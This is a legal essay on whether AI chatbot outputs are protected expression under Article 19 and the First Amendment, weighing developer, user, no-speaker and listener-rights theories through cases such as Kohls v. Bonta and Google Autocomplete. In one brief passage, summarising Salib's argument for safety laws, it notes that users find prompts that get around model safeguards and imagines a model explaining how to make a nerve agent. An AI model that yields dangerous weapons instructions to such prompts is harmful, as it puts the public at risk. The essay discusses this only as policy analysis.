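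Other scholars would draw the line elsewhere. Moses (2026), in *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'*, considers the rule needlessly complicated. Moses would deny protection to an output at the moment of generation simply because it is not human, unless it has some connection to a user or receiver. Moses does not list a connection to the developer as an exception. By contrast, Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms* presents Francesca Procaccini and Wendy Tam's view that the First Amendment covers algorithms that craft content. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) likewise objects that denying protection would "excise human agency" from a new environment for communication. A developer's policy on satire certainly involves human agency, but the developer's agency is much harder to find in the peacock. The sounder position is that a developer expresses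 itself through the policies and characters it writes, and only faintly through the resulting sentences.

### The price of claiming an output

A company that claims an output as its speech also makes it easier for others to sue over it. Google has described its outputs differently in different lawsuits. In 2006, when a children's information site sued over its poor ranking, a lawyer for Google called the company's evaluation of websites "entirely subjective". In 2012, when Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued over the words Google suggested when people typed her name, the company described the suggestions as the result of "several objective factors". Grimmelmann explains that both positions were attractive because an editor can resist regulation of its rankings but must answer for what it publishes, whereas a conduit is usually not responsible for what passes through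 it.

In the United States this choice affects immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that somebody else provided. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. A federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect the company from claims based on them. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* describes the resulting relationship between the First Amendment and Section 230 as inverse.

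An AI developer would find it harder than TikTok to argue that someone else provided the content, because the developer's model generates the text. If the developer also told a court that the text was its own expression, it would all but give up that argument. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, oppose blanket immunity and expect immunity to depend on a system's technical design. For instance, a system that accurately quotes a web page has a better case for immunity than one that invents an accusation.

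A developer is not automatically liable for an output because it counts as the speaker. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, argues that AI output probably enjoys broad protection but remains subject to the usual exceptions, including defamation. The same is true of newspapers, and a person suing one for libel usually has to prove fault. Mark Walters failed to prove it in his suit against OpenAI. A developer's arguments can still conflict. To claim an output as editorial expression, it has to emphasise its control over the model, but to deny fault, it will want to emphasise that nobody could have foreseen the false statement. Both can be true, since an editor may choose a columnist carefully and still miss an error. But the more often a company says it could not have known what its model would produce, the less convincing it is when it calls the output its own opinion.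 Developers therefore have a good reason to rely on their users' rights, as Character Technologies did.

### The German autocomplete ruling

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), addressed the attribution of machine-generated words nearly a decade before ChatGPT. In *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), Google's search box had suggested adding "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud) to the name of a man identified as R.S. He and his company said this violated their personality rights, which in German law protect reputation among other interests. According to *Germany*, a report by the digital-rights network EDRi, Google's standard defence in such disputes was that it had no control over the word combinations its software suggested.

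WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12* explains that the court treated Google as a creator of content, without the legal privilege of an intermediary, because autocomplete creates new data out of users' behaviour. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the court faulted Google only for failing to take adequate precautions, not for developing the software. Google had no general duty to check suggestions in advance, but once someone told it about an unlawful suggestion, it had to prevent further violations. The judges sent the case back to the lower court.

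A chatbot's output is even more clearly new content than a two-word autocomplete suggestion, so a German court could readily attribute it to the company that runs the system. The company's duty to act once notified would be harder to apply than it is for autocomplete, which tends to repeat the same phrase. A chatbot can make the same false accusation in different words each time, so blocking one sentence would not be enough.

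The ruling is less helpful to a developer claiming a right. It shows that a company can be responsible for words no employee chose, which weakens the argument that unpredictability breaks every link between company and output. But a company can be responsible for something without expressing anything by it, as a factory owner is responsible for the factory's smoke. Google could likewise be responsible for the word "fraud" without holding the opinion that R.S. was a fraudster.

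### The developer's claim under Article 19

Austin and Levy's objection rests on the meaning of "speech", so it carries less weight under Article 19, which protects imparting "information and ideas". People can impart information and ideas that they did not write themselves, as a bookseller does without having read every book in the shop. A developer's staff could argue that by offering a chatbot to the public, they impart whatever it generates. The government would reply that a bookseller passes on what an author wanted to communicate, so the staff's argument still depends on whether text that nobody composed counts as information or ideas.

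The larger obstacle is that the company cannot bring the claim to the Human Rights Committee. An employee would have to bring it and show that the restriction affected her own freedom to impart information or ideas. The employee who wrote the pirate character could make a reasonable case if the government banned it for mocking kings. Like Allan Singer with his shop signs, she would be defending a message she had chosen. The author of a fixed message would be in a similar position. But an engineer who helped train the model on millions of documents would struggle to identify any message of her own.

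In Europe the developer could complain in its own name, without needing to find such an employee. It would still have to show that it was imparting something, and specific written policies would help prove this. It would also have to accept the "duties and responsibilities" that Article 10 of the European Convention attaches to expression, as Article 19(3) does. If it claimed a defamatory output as its own, it would have little ground to object to a court asking what care it had taken.

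The developer's claim is therefore most useful against laws that target its policies. If the president's government ordered every chatbot to stop producing political satire, the employee who wrote the rule allowing it could argue that the order overrode her editorial decision. A law that required a model to give particular answers would raise the related problem of compelled speech. If the government deleted only the peacock poem, the employee would struggle to explain what it had stopped her from saying, while the user who asked for the poem could explain this more easily in their own case.

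## Is an output the user's expression?

The user who asked for the satirical poem typed a prompt and may then have posted the result under her own name. Posting the poem is much easier to bring within Article 19 than writing the prompt, because paragraph 2 protects people who impart information and ideas and does not require them to have composed the words. It is harder to say whether she expressed anything by prompting, and the answer depends on how much of the poem came from her.

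### Publishing an output

People often express themselves in words that somebody else wrote. A senator delivers a speechwriter's speech, and a striker carries a placard that the union printed. In *Kivenmaa v. Finland* (1994), a member of a political youth organisation raised a banner near the presidential palace in Helsinki, criticising a visiting head of state's human rights record, and the police took it down. The Human Rights Committee held that she had exercised her freedom of expression by raising the banner. It did not ask who had thought of the wording. A user who posts a chatbot's poem about her president can likewise claim that she is exercising her freedom of expression by posting it, even if she has not edited the poem.

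A user does not have to agree with an output for sharing it to count as her expression. A Turkish user who shared a screenshot of Grok insulting President Erdogan, with the comment "look what it came up with", would be giving people information about how a widely used chatbot behaves, whether or not she endorsed the insult. Publishing also brings responsibilities, so a user who posts a chatbot's false accusation as fact may be held accountable for it.

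Her claim is weaker if nobody reads the text before it goes out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* proposes that American courts ask where the human contribution to an output lies and how predictable the output was given that contribution. One of its examples is a "pink-slime" operation (one that imitates local news) that publishes hundreds of AI-generated articles a day with only nominal human review. Courts would presume that the operation was not a speaker unless its reviewers had made meaningful editorial choices. Article 19 may protect more, since it does not require people to read what they impart. But an operator who did not know what was in the articles would struggle to explain how a ban had stopped him from saying anything. The Knight piece acknowledges that its proposal might discourage people who use AI to express themselves and cannot afford to defend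 that use in court.

### *Kohls v. Bonta* and other deepfake cases

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign in which an AI-generated imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it and on 17 September signed two bills against election deepfakes (realistic fake recordings). Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

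One of the laws, AB 2839, prohibited people from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" election content with malice in the 120 days before an election, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. It covered realistic fakes of candidates doing or saying things they never did or said, if the fakes were likely to harm the candidates' reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received such content could sue. Satirists could escape liability only by adding a prominent label.

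Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny, partly because the law punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. Legislators had cited robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from the polls. But he thought the state could have used narrower measures, such as a ban on false statements about when and where to vote. The compulsory label would have filled the whole screen in many videos and, in his words, "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. At the hearing, California's lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris video.

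Mendez treated the videos as the satirists' own speech, although software had produced the politicians' voices. He wrote that "novel mediums of speech" deserve equal protection. This helps users who claim outputs as their own expression, but California had defended its law mainly by comparing it to fraud and defamation laws and pointing to its exemption for labelled satire. Mendez therefore had little reason to consider whether the software's contribution made the videos any less the satirists' speech. The law also applied to people who distributed content, so he did not have to decide whether prompting alone is expression. His ruling is compatible with Judge Conway's order in *Garcia*, which concerned a chatbot's replies in private conversation.

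The injunction protects only the plaintiffs: Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and a third humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert. The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or remove deceptive election content. Mendez entered judgment against it the same day, having found that it conflicted with Section 230, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. California appealed in September 2025. X, the video platform Rumble and others have asked the appeals court to keep AB 2655 blocked, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The arguments that the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes from the plaintiffs' March 2026 brief also concern that law. No appeal ruling had emerged by early December 2026.

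A federal judge reached a similar result in Montana in September 2026, ruling that the state could not stop a former legislator and a political committee from using AI-generated advertisements in that year's election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). The judge found that the restrictions probably violated the First Amendment (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*).

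### The model as an instrument

Some advocates argue that prompting a model is also expression, because the model is an instrument like a camera or a word processor. OpenGlobalRights' *Regulation of generative AI must protect freedom of expression* makes this argument for human rights campaigners. People film police misconduct with their phones, and a right to record the police would mean little if it did not cover filming with a phone. On this view, people likewise keep their rights when they use a language model to shape a message.

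EFF (2025) and the Center for Democracy and Technology told Judge Conway's court that creating and using a language model's outputs involve several forms of speech. The user's speech is in how she writes her prompts, according to Neowin's *The EFF's latest legal battle reveals a grim free speech fight*. EFF also warned that people who think of a chatbot as a talking robot, including some judges, can overlook the human choices behind its words.

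The usual objection is that a one-line prompt does not determine the output's content. A camera records the scene in front of it, and a translator starts with a complete text, but the user who wanted a poem supplied one sentence and got twenty lines, including a peacock she had not asked for. She seems less like a photographer than like a magazine editor who commissions a cartoon about the president without knowing what the artist will draw.

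Photographers do not control everything in their pictures either. A street photographer may take two hundred pictures, notice a passing dog only later, and publish the one with the dog in it. A user who rejects four drafts and keeps the fifth makes the same kind of choice. The comparison works well for users who revise and select, but not for one who accepts the first output, though even she has contributed something. An editor who commissions a cartoon mocking the president, for example, has expressed a view of him before the artist starts drawing. The view that AI is the user's instrument is therefore convincing to the extent that the user decided what the output would convey, and a user can decide quite a lot or almost nothing in a one-line prompt.

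The prompt is plainly the user's expression. A government that punished her for typing it would be punishing her own words and her attempt to seek information or ideas, which Article 19 protects by name. The dispute is about the output, for instance when a government orders a chatbot to delete the poem before she has done anything with it. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* argues that even then there is no need to find a human speaker, because American courts protect speech that nobody can readily attribute to a particular person. That argument relies on the output's value to its audience and does not make the output the user's expression.

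### The Council of Europe's four criteria

The Council of Europe, which regards the protection of AI-assisted expression as still debated, asks decision-makers in paragraph 40 of its Guidance Note to consider four things:

- whether an individual directed the expression, or the system produced it in a partly or fully automated way or through an autonomous AI agent;
- the technical and design choices at each layer of the system and the reasons for them, including how developers built, trained, evaluated and deployed the model, and what those choices were meant to do to freedom of expression and actually did;
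- the substance of what the human expression conveys, given that an output draws both on the user's prompt and on earlier expression in the training data or in retrieved sources;
- the relationship between the human input and the output, including how far the output "reflects, transforms, or diverges from the user's original intent".

The Council adds in an endnote that the list is not exhaustive and that it is not advocating any "quasi-human right" for AI-generated content. It assumes that freedom of expression should protect everything a person expresses, whether through a medium she fully controls or indirectly through a generative AI product. The Council thus accepts the instrument view in principle, and the criteria help to show when a person is really expressing something through the product.

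The criterion on design choices is the hardest to apply to users, who do not make those choices and rarely know about them. It would be unfair for a user to lose protection because a developer had trained its model badly. The criterion is more sensibly used to identify which parts of an output came from the developer. If a company had secretly trained its model to praise one party, a user who asked for a neutral summary of an election and received that praise would not be responsible for it and could hardly claim it as her own opinion.

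The Guidance Note is not binding. An expert committee drafted it and consulted the public in summer 2025, according to a Council of Europe meeting report, and the steering committee on media then adopted it. The version sent to the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, was the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), dated 10 March. Paragraph 40 and its endnotes are identical in both versions. The Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers’ Deputies on 8 April 2026* (2026) records that the deputies only "took note" of the document, although they adopted three formal recommendations on other subjects that day. The European Court of Human Rights could cite the criteria but does not have to follow them.

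### Five uses of a model

Suppose a woman drafts a letter to her local newspaper accusing the mayor of neglecting a bridge, and asks a model to correct it. The letter is her expression on any reading of the criteria, because she directed the work, all the substance is hers, and the result says what she meant. The model may still change her style. The Council of Europe cites Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), who found that AI suggestions pushed people's writing towards Western styles. If the model softens "the mayor lied" to "the mayor was mistaken", that sentence no longer matches her intent, but the letter as a whole is still her expression.

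An activist who writes a speech in Kurdish and has a model translate it into English also has a strong claim that the translation is her expression, because the ideas are hers. Unlike the letter writer, she may be unable to check the result. The Council notes that English dominates training data and that speakers of less common languages are less likely to get high-quality information from these systems, so the model's design could affect the translation. If she called for a work stoppage and the English version reads as a call for an armed strike, a prosecutor who relied only on the English would be charging her with something she had not said. A court should treat the speech as her expression without attributing the error to her.

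A third user wants a picture of the finance minister fishing for coins in a dry fountain while pensioners hold his bucket. He describes the scene in detail, rejects eleven versions and keeps the twelfth. The model determined how the minister's coat hangs and what the pensioners look like, but the joke is the user's and the picture conveys it. His claim that the picture is his expression is nearly as strong as a cartoonist's would be, even before he shows it to anyone.

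A student who types "write an essay about compulsory voting" has a much weaker claim. She chose the subject but no position on it. Which side the essay takes, if any, probably depends more on how the developer trained the model than on her. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), cited by the Council of Europe, people who used AI produced better ideas individually, but their ideas as a group were 41 per cent less diverse, which suggests that much of the substance came from the model. If the student had asked for the best case against compulsory voting, she would at least have chosen the conclusion. If she reads the essay, agrees with it and publishes it, she imparts its ideas however little she contributed to the draft.

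The satirical poem falls between the fountain picture and the student's essay. The user chose the target and decided to mock him, but she wrote none of the jokes. She has a modest claim to the poem as her expression when it appears on her screen, and a strong one once she posts it.

Finally, suppose a shopkeeper gives an AI agent access to his social media account and tells it to keep the account active. Overnight, it posts an attack on a candidate for mayor. He gave no instruction about the election and may support the candidate, so the post is hardly his expression. It would be different if he had told the agent to post a daily reminder of the candidate's broken promises. A court might still hold him responsible for the attack he didn't request. In August 2026 an American appeals court held that, under federal hacking law, a person and not an AI agent does the "accessing", according to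 Techdirt's *9th circuit* page, which adds that the challenge is to work out which person. But responsibility would not make the post his opinion, any more than it made autocomplete suggestions Google's opinion. If the shopkeeper reads the post the next morning and shares it, he adopts it and can then defend it as his own expression.

### Why copyright gives a different answer

Users have a weaker claim under American copyright law. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. The US Copyright Office thinks prompting does not usually give users that kind of control, and concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not make a user the author of an output, partly because the same prompt can produce many different results. Users can still claim copyright in their own writing where it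 remains recognisable in an output, and in their creative changes to the output.

Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office refused to register it because he would not disclaim the parts the software had generated. Stephen Thaler, who lost the March 2025 appeal over machine authorship, had named his machine as the sole author. The judges declined to consider his later argument that he was the author, so they did not decide whether a user who writes prompts can be the author of the output.

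A government lawyer might use these decisions to argue that an output cannot be a user's expression if she is not its author. OpenGlobalRights warns that if governments apply copyright's distinction in other areas of law, they might regulate AI-generated content more harshly than human writing. The lawyer's argument fails for people who publish outputs. An actor who recites a Shakespeare sonnet at a protest owns no copyright in it, but police who silenced him would interfere with his expression. Similarly, a politician who delivers a ghostwritten speech is expressing himself, even though the ghostwriter may be its author and not believe what it says.

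The argument is also weak for people who only prompt, because copyright gives an author exclusive control over particular words or images but leaves everyone free to use the ideas behind them. The Copyright Office could therefore treat most prompts as instructions that convey ideas and give them no weight. Article 19 protects "information and ideas", so it covers the contribution of a user who supplied only the idea for a satirical picture. The Copyright Office's findings about control remain relevant to how closely an output follows the user's intent, but they do not determine whether she expressed anything. If officials had banned Allen from exhibiting his picture, he could have complained that they were suppressing his expression, even if he had no right to stop others from copying it.

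## Is an output no one's expression?

The developer has a fair claim to its rule on political satire, and the user to the idea of mocking the president, but neither thought of the peacock. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) and *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) conclude from gaps like this that most outputs are nobody's protected speech. Meetali Jain, whose organisation brought the *Garcia* suit, takes a similar view. Navaroli reports that she distinguishes words from speech and thinks only speech deserves protection.

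The argument is that expression needs a person who means to communicate something. The model has no intentions that the law recognises, the developer does not know what the model will produce, and the user did not compose the result. Nobody therefore expresses anything through the output, and a government that restricts it is regulating a product, much as it regulates electricity.

### Scraps of cloth and a haiku

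Atkinson and his two co-authors rely on *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), in which the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the black armbands some pupils wore to school in 1965 to protest against the Vietnam War. The amendment does not protect black cloth in general, so a city can order a garment factory to throw away its scraps without raising a free speech issue. In their view, the armbands are different because the pupils meant something by them.

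Atkinson and colleagues explain earlier rulings about software in the same way. Around 2000, American courts treated source code as speech in disputes over whether researchers could share encryption programs, because programmers write code partly to explain ideas to one another. Atkinson and colleagues argue that no one writes a chatbot's answer for that purpose, even if readers find meaning in it. They compare the answer to a large rock in which a walker may see the meaning of life; a city that removes the rock has not censored anyone. They confine their claim to large general-purpose models, and accept that a developer who directs a model to produce a particular output may be speaking.

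Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, asks whose speech an output could be and rules out the candidates one at a time. He observes that a designer who wants her video game to condemn totalitarian rule has to keep all its scenes, including randomly generated ones, consistent with that message. By contrast, the developer of a general-purpose model wants it to be able to discuss anything. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of a beetle called the western corn rootworm, even though OpenAI's engineers presumably had nothing to say about the subject.

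To test whether an output is the user's speech, Salib had GPT-4 write a haiku about fettuccine alfredo. The haiku mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe does not include. If a friend had written the poem at his request, the mistake would have been the friend's, and Salib thinks the same reasoning applies when software writes it. The other possible speakers are the company, whose speech rights derive from those of the people in it, and the model. Salib is willing to call outputs speech, but only the model's, and the model has no constitutional right to protection.

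### What the argument needs from computer science

Atkinson and colleagues support their legal argument by claiming that a model has no beliefs, no sense of what people are thinking, no notion of truth and no capacity for significant innovation. They compare it to a parrot and regard everything it produces as hallucination that often happens to match reality. Salib thinks tests have refuted the strongest form of the parrot comparison, because models form general rules from their training data and use them to solve new problems. He is right, and the claim about innovation is now wrong, since models produce original results in mathematics. Salib leaves open the harder question of whether a model has experiences of any kind.

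The legal conclusion is the same whichever side of this dispute is right. Atkinson and colleagues say that even a gorilla signing deliberately has no First Amendment rights, and they would accept a rule based on direct human involvement instead of intent. Likewise, a model could not bring a complaint under the ICCPR even if it meant every word of the poem.

The important technical claim, which both works share with Austin and Levy, is that nobody writes or can fully interpret the rules a trained model follows. The developer therefore cannot know in advance that a request for satire will yield a peacock.

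### Salib's case for safety laws

Salib wants governments to be able to regulate outputs because he fears that models will help people make chemical and biological weapons or attack infrastructure. A legislature cannot require safe code when nobody knows what safe code looks like, but it can require developers to test what a model produces and forbid the release of any model that fails. The law would also need a margin of error, because users regularly find prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A model that explains how to make tear gas or rat poison during testing might, after release, explain how to make the nerve agent VX.

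If outputs were protected speech, such laws would be subject to American rules designed for human speakers. A court applying strict scrutiny might uphold a ban on VX instructions but strike down its extension to related material. Under the incitement test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government would have to show that the speech was directed at producing imminent lawless action. Often no one intended a model's dangerous answer, and testers may discover it long before anyone could act on it.

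Salib may be right that calling outputs speech would have bad consequences, but that does not show they are not speech. The consequences are also milder under Article 19, because the three-part test has no separate requirement that a speaker intended harm. A government could easily name a legitimate aim for a law against weapons instructions, though it would still have to justify applying that law to rat poison. Salib also classifies outputs by their source, not their danger, so a theory he developed with nerve agents in mind applies equally to a poem about a president.

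### Does Article 19 require intent?

Atkinson and colleagues argue that the First Amendment protects speech and not "the mere transmission of information". That argument is harder to make about Article 19, which expressly protects seeking, receiving and imparting information. The drafters listed information as well as ideas, so they evidently wanted to protect more than opinions and arguments.

A government lawyer would answer that paragraph 2 grants freedom of expression, that seeking, receiving and imparting are only parts of that freedom, and that there is no expression unless somebody expresses something. The wording permits that reading, but the Human Rights Committee has not applied it to official records. In its 2011 general comment, the Committee reads paragraph 2 as including a right of access to records that public bodies hold, whatever their form or source. The same year, in *Toktakunov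 v. Kyrgyzstan*, it found a violation when officials refused to disclose how many people had received death sentences. The complainant's claim did not depend on whether an official had meant to communicate anything by recording those figures. But officials had compiled them, so the case does not decide what happens when no human being is involved.

Other material without an obvious speaker helps to test the point. A database of court judgments has compilers who decided what to include, though perhaps none of them read a given entry. It is harder to find a speaker for an automatic air-quality station, whose sensor measures soot every hour and whose software publishes the figure before anyone has seen it. If a mayor shut down the feed in the week of a marathon because the numbers were embarrassing, residents would have a good complaint under Article 19. The mayor would have a weak defence in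 arguing that nobody had meant to tell them anything. A weather app's rain forecast is similar, except that it is a prediction and may be wrong.

Defenders of the no-speaker argument could reply that somebody installed the station to inform people, but a developer also offers its chatbot partly to inform people. If such a general purpose is enough to make someone the speaker, most factual chatbot outputs have a speaker too. Otherwise, the station's readings have no speaker either, and the residents' complaint must rest on something other than a speaker's intent.

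Generated poems are a harder case, because people don't usually read poems for facts. The closest comparison is art that uses chance. John Cage wrote *Imaginary Landscape No. 4* (1951) for twelve radios. The score specifies how the performers turn the dials, but what the audience hears depends on what the stations are broadcasting. Police who stopped a performance would interfere with the performers' expression, even though the performers didn't know what sounds to expect. Yet nobody would attribute a newsreader's sentence heard during the piece to Cage or the performers. People can express themselves by setting up a process whose results they cannot foresee, but that does not make every result their statement.

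Even in American law, intent may matter less than Atkinson and colleagues suggest. AEI cites *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, in which a federal appeals court treated computer code as speech because it often conveys information that a human can understand and assess. But people had written that code, so the judges did not have to consider text without an author.

Article 19 probably protects seeking and receiving information even when no one intended the particular words. Imparting is different because it is something a person does, and it is difficult to impart a poem without meaning to. A user who posts an AI-generated poem means to impart it, but a developer whose staff have never seen the poem has a weaker claim to be imparting it.

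### Do the developers' rulebooks supply a speaker?

A developer might count as the speaker of an output because it wrote rules for the model, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, extends the editorial argument to a company's alignment goals and guardrails.

Salib discusses training in general, but his answer also applies to published rulebooks. He imagines a developer who trains a model to share her Buddhist values. The model can still discuss the weather or the history of the Yucatán, and it may name Paul McCartney as its favourite Beatle when she prefers John Lennon. He compares her to a mother who teaches her child to be kind. When the child says, "I love Aunt Jennifer," the mother, who does not like Jennifer much, has not made that remark herself.

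The comparison of a developer to a mother works for most answers but not all, because a developer might give a model written instructions for discussing elections, which a mother does not normally give her child. If the developer requires the model to include a crisis line's number whenever a user mentions suicide, it has decided part of what that user will read. Atkinson and colleagues allow for such cases, saying that protection becomes more likely the more a developer directs a model. Salib also accepts that training a model on chosen material might be expressive even if the model's later outputs are not.

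Unlike the model, the child also has rights of its own, which a government violates by silencing the child. If a government silences a model and the developer's claim is rejected, there may be no speaker who can object. The family comparison helps show that the output is not the developer's speech, but it does not show that suppressing the output harms nobody.

Atkinson and colleagues also point to developers' disclaimers, such as Google's notice that Gemini's suggestions "don't represent Google's views". Newspapers print similar notices beside guest columns without giving up their right to publish the columns. Although a disclaimer is good evidence that a company does not hold an opinion, it does little to show that the company has no interest in conveying it.

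Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, looks more widely for human involvement. Courts would ask how much of the training data people created, whether the system operates independently of human instruction, and whether prompts meaningfully shape the results. For current chatbots, Mwafulirwa concludes, "the human link remains unbroken". That is true in the sense that thousands of poets helped make the peacock poem possible, but none of them was writing about this president, and people can help cause a text without saying anything through it.

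### Could a state forbid chatbots to criticise it?

Barthold warns that if outputs were not expression, the government could require chatbots to give certain answers and forbid others. He recalls the library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where political books disappear from the shelves and rewritten histories replace the old ones. A government that controlled a model could make such changes faster and with less chance of being noticed.

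Lawyers often defend free expression for its contribution to self-fulfilment, democracy or the search for truth, but they also defend it out of suspicion of government control. Bassini argues that this suspicion is equally relevant whether a person or a machine produced the content, so the lack of a speaker should not settle the question.

Defenders of the no-speaker argument reply that people remain free to speak for themselves. Atkinson and colleagues distinguish generating an output from using it, just as making black cloth differs from wearing it in protest. Salib agrees that someone who reads a chatbot's slogan and posts it has made it her own speech. So the president could not use this argument to punish the user for posting the satirical poem. But under it he could order the developer to stop its model from generating such poems, which would leave her with none to post.

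Salib accepts that consequence. He compares it to punishing an official who leaks documents, which deprives newspapers of stories without regulating what they print. But a state punishes leakers to protect secrets it may have good reason to keep, whereas a president has no comparable interest in avoiding ridicule. The freedom to use outputs also does little for someone who asks a chatbot how the government handled a drought, reads the answer and tells nobody.

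Defenders also point out that other laws restrain the state. Atkinson and colleagues mention due process, protection against arbitrary government action, and the US Constitution's ban on bills of attainder (laws that punish particular people without trial). They also quote Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, who would apply the rule against viewpoint discrimination in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* to machine speech, even if such speech deserved no protection of its own. Under his approach, a government could not, for example, ban an algorithm from targeting ads for Republicans while allowing it to target ads for Democrats.

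That rule would invalidate a law that banned only criticism of the president. But *R.A.V.* is a First Amendment case, and Lessig calls neutrality a First Amendment value. Defenders cannot consistently rely on it while maintaining that the First Amendment does not apply to outputs. Salib is unsure whether a government could ban outputs for their viewpoint, and he is especially troubled by restrictions that distort what people can hear "in service of political orthodoxy".

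The ICCPR offers a similar safeguard outside Article 19. Article 26 guarantees equal protection of the law without discrimination on grounds that include political opinion. If a law let chatbots generate praise of the president but not satire, a user who opposed him could argue that it treated her worse than his supporters because of her opinion. Article 26 would be much harder to use against an even-handed ban, such as one that forbade chatbots to discuss any politician or blocked them completely during an election.

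The no-speaker argument could also harm people who write without AI. In *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, Branum (2026) points out that if the law protects human expression but not a machine's, somebody has to tell them apart. Suppose an anonymous account posts a satire of the president, and a ministry declares that a bot runs the account. To defend the post, its author may have to come forward and show that a person wrote it or chose to publish it, which may be unsafe.

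Software cannot reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 for low accuracy, and researchers have found that such tools disproportionately misclassify writing by non-native English speakers. Governments or platforms might instead make everyone who posts prove that they are a real person, but that could take away people's anonymity without showing who wrote the text. Branum acknowledges that this problem does not arise when a law regulates a known chatbot provider, for example, if the president ordered the developer to stop generating satire. Her objection is strongest against a general rule for online text.

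### No speaker, or no one's right?

Often no one speaks through an output. For example, neither the company nor the user had the answer about high-altitude dumplings in mind. The claim is less true of the satirical poem, because the user chose its target and tone, and it is plainly false of a message that an employee wrote for the software to display. A court could therefore accept the no-speaker argument for some outputs without accepting it for all.

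Suppressing an output that is no one's expression may still affect someone's rights, and even the argument's main defenders do not claim otherwise. Atkinson and colleagues deny that users have a free-speech right to receive outputs, but if a law is likely to affect what people go on to say, they would still require the government to pass a weak form of intermediate scrutiny. Intermediate scrutiny usually requires an important aim and a reasonable fit between that aim and the law. Salib would give some protection to people's interest in hearing outputs and in using them as tools for their own speech.

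The claim that no one's right is affected is even harder to defend under Article 19. The user sought a poem, and the president's order would stop her from receiving it. She could make that complaint even if no one had meant the lines about the peacock.

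## Are outputs protected because people have a right to receive them?

Several scholars would protect AI outputs for the sake of the people who want to read them, without first identifying a speaker. They reason that a reader denied a poem loses the same text whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Article 19 suits this argument because it explicitly mentions seeking and receiving information. European and American lawyers have reached similar conclusions from legal texts that support the argument less directly.

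### Aswad's argument

Aswad argues that individuals' right under Article 19 to seek and receive information of any kind covers AI outputs. A government that restricts outputs therefore restricts that right and has to meet the three-part test. Aswad also argues that companies offering general-purpose systems should respect freedom of expression as part of their wider responsibility for human rights. Aswad's argument does not depend on whether the creators of these systems also have free-speech rights in the outputs.

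The argument depends mostly on the claim that outputs are information. Joan Barata, a free-expression lawyer, made a similar claim at a symposium that The Future of Free Speech (2023) summarised. He said that how Article 19 applies to generative AI is unexplored, but thought the article most likely protects AI-generated content because it protects information and ideas however they are created.

This argument is easy to accept for the dumpling recipe, from which a cook can learn how long to steam dough in the Andes. The satirical poem conveys the idea that the president is vain, and Article 19 covers ideas too. An invented court case is harder, because a reader who believes it ends up worse informed. But the Human Rights Committee wrote in its 2011 general comment that the treaty does not permit general bans on expressing erroneous opinions or incorrect interpretations of past events. Falsity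 therefore affects whether a restriction is justified, not whether Article 19 covers the output. A page of random characters would probably fall outside Article 19, since nobody could learn anything from it.

The word "seek" also supports the user's claim. When a committee of the UN General Assembly settled the wording in 1961, some delegations wanted to replace it with "gather", which sounded less like prying, but the majority kept it. Someone who searches an archive for a letter that was never written has still sought information. Likewise, a user seeks information as soon as she types her request. A ban on answering her takes effect before any text exists, so a court would have no author to look for.

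### Bassini and the European Convention

Article 10 of the European Convention protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas" but omits the freedom to seek them. Bassini bases the case for protecting outputs on the right to receive them. He draws on Katja de Vries, who argued that because an AI system cannot be a victim of a violation under the Convention, the "passive side" of free expression is the best way to protect what it generates.

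Bassini cites *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v. Sweden* (2008), in which a couple of Iraqi origin rented a flat in a Stockholm suburb and put up a satellite dish to watch television in Arabic and Farsi. Their landlord objected, and a Swedish court allowed the landlord to evict them and their three children. The European Court of Human Rights found that Sweden had failed to protect the family's freedom to receive information, and said this freedom could extend to cultural expression and pure entertainment. A user who wanted the satirical poem only to laugh at it could rely on that reasoning.

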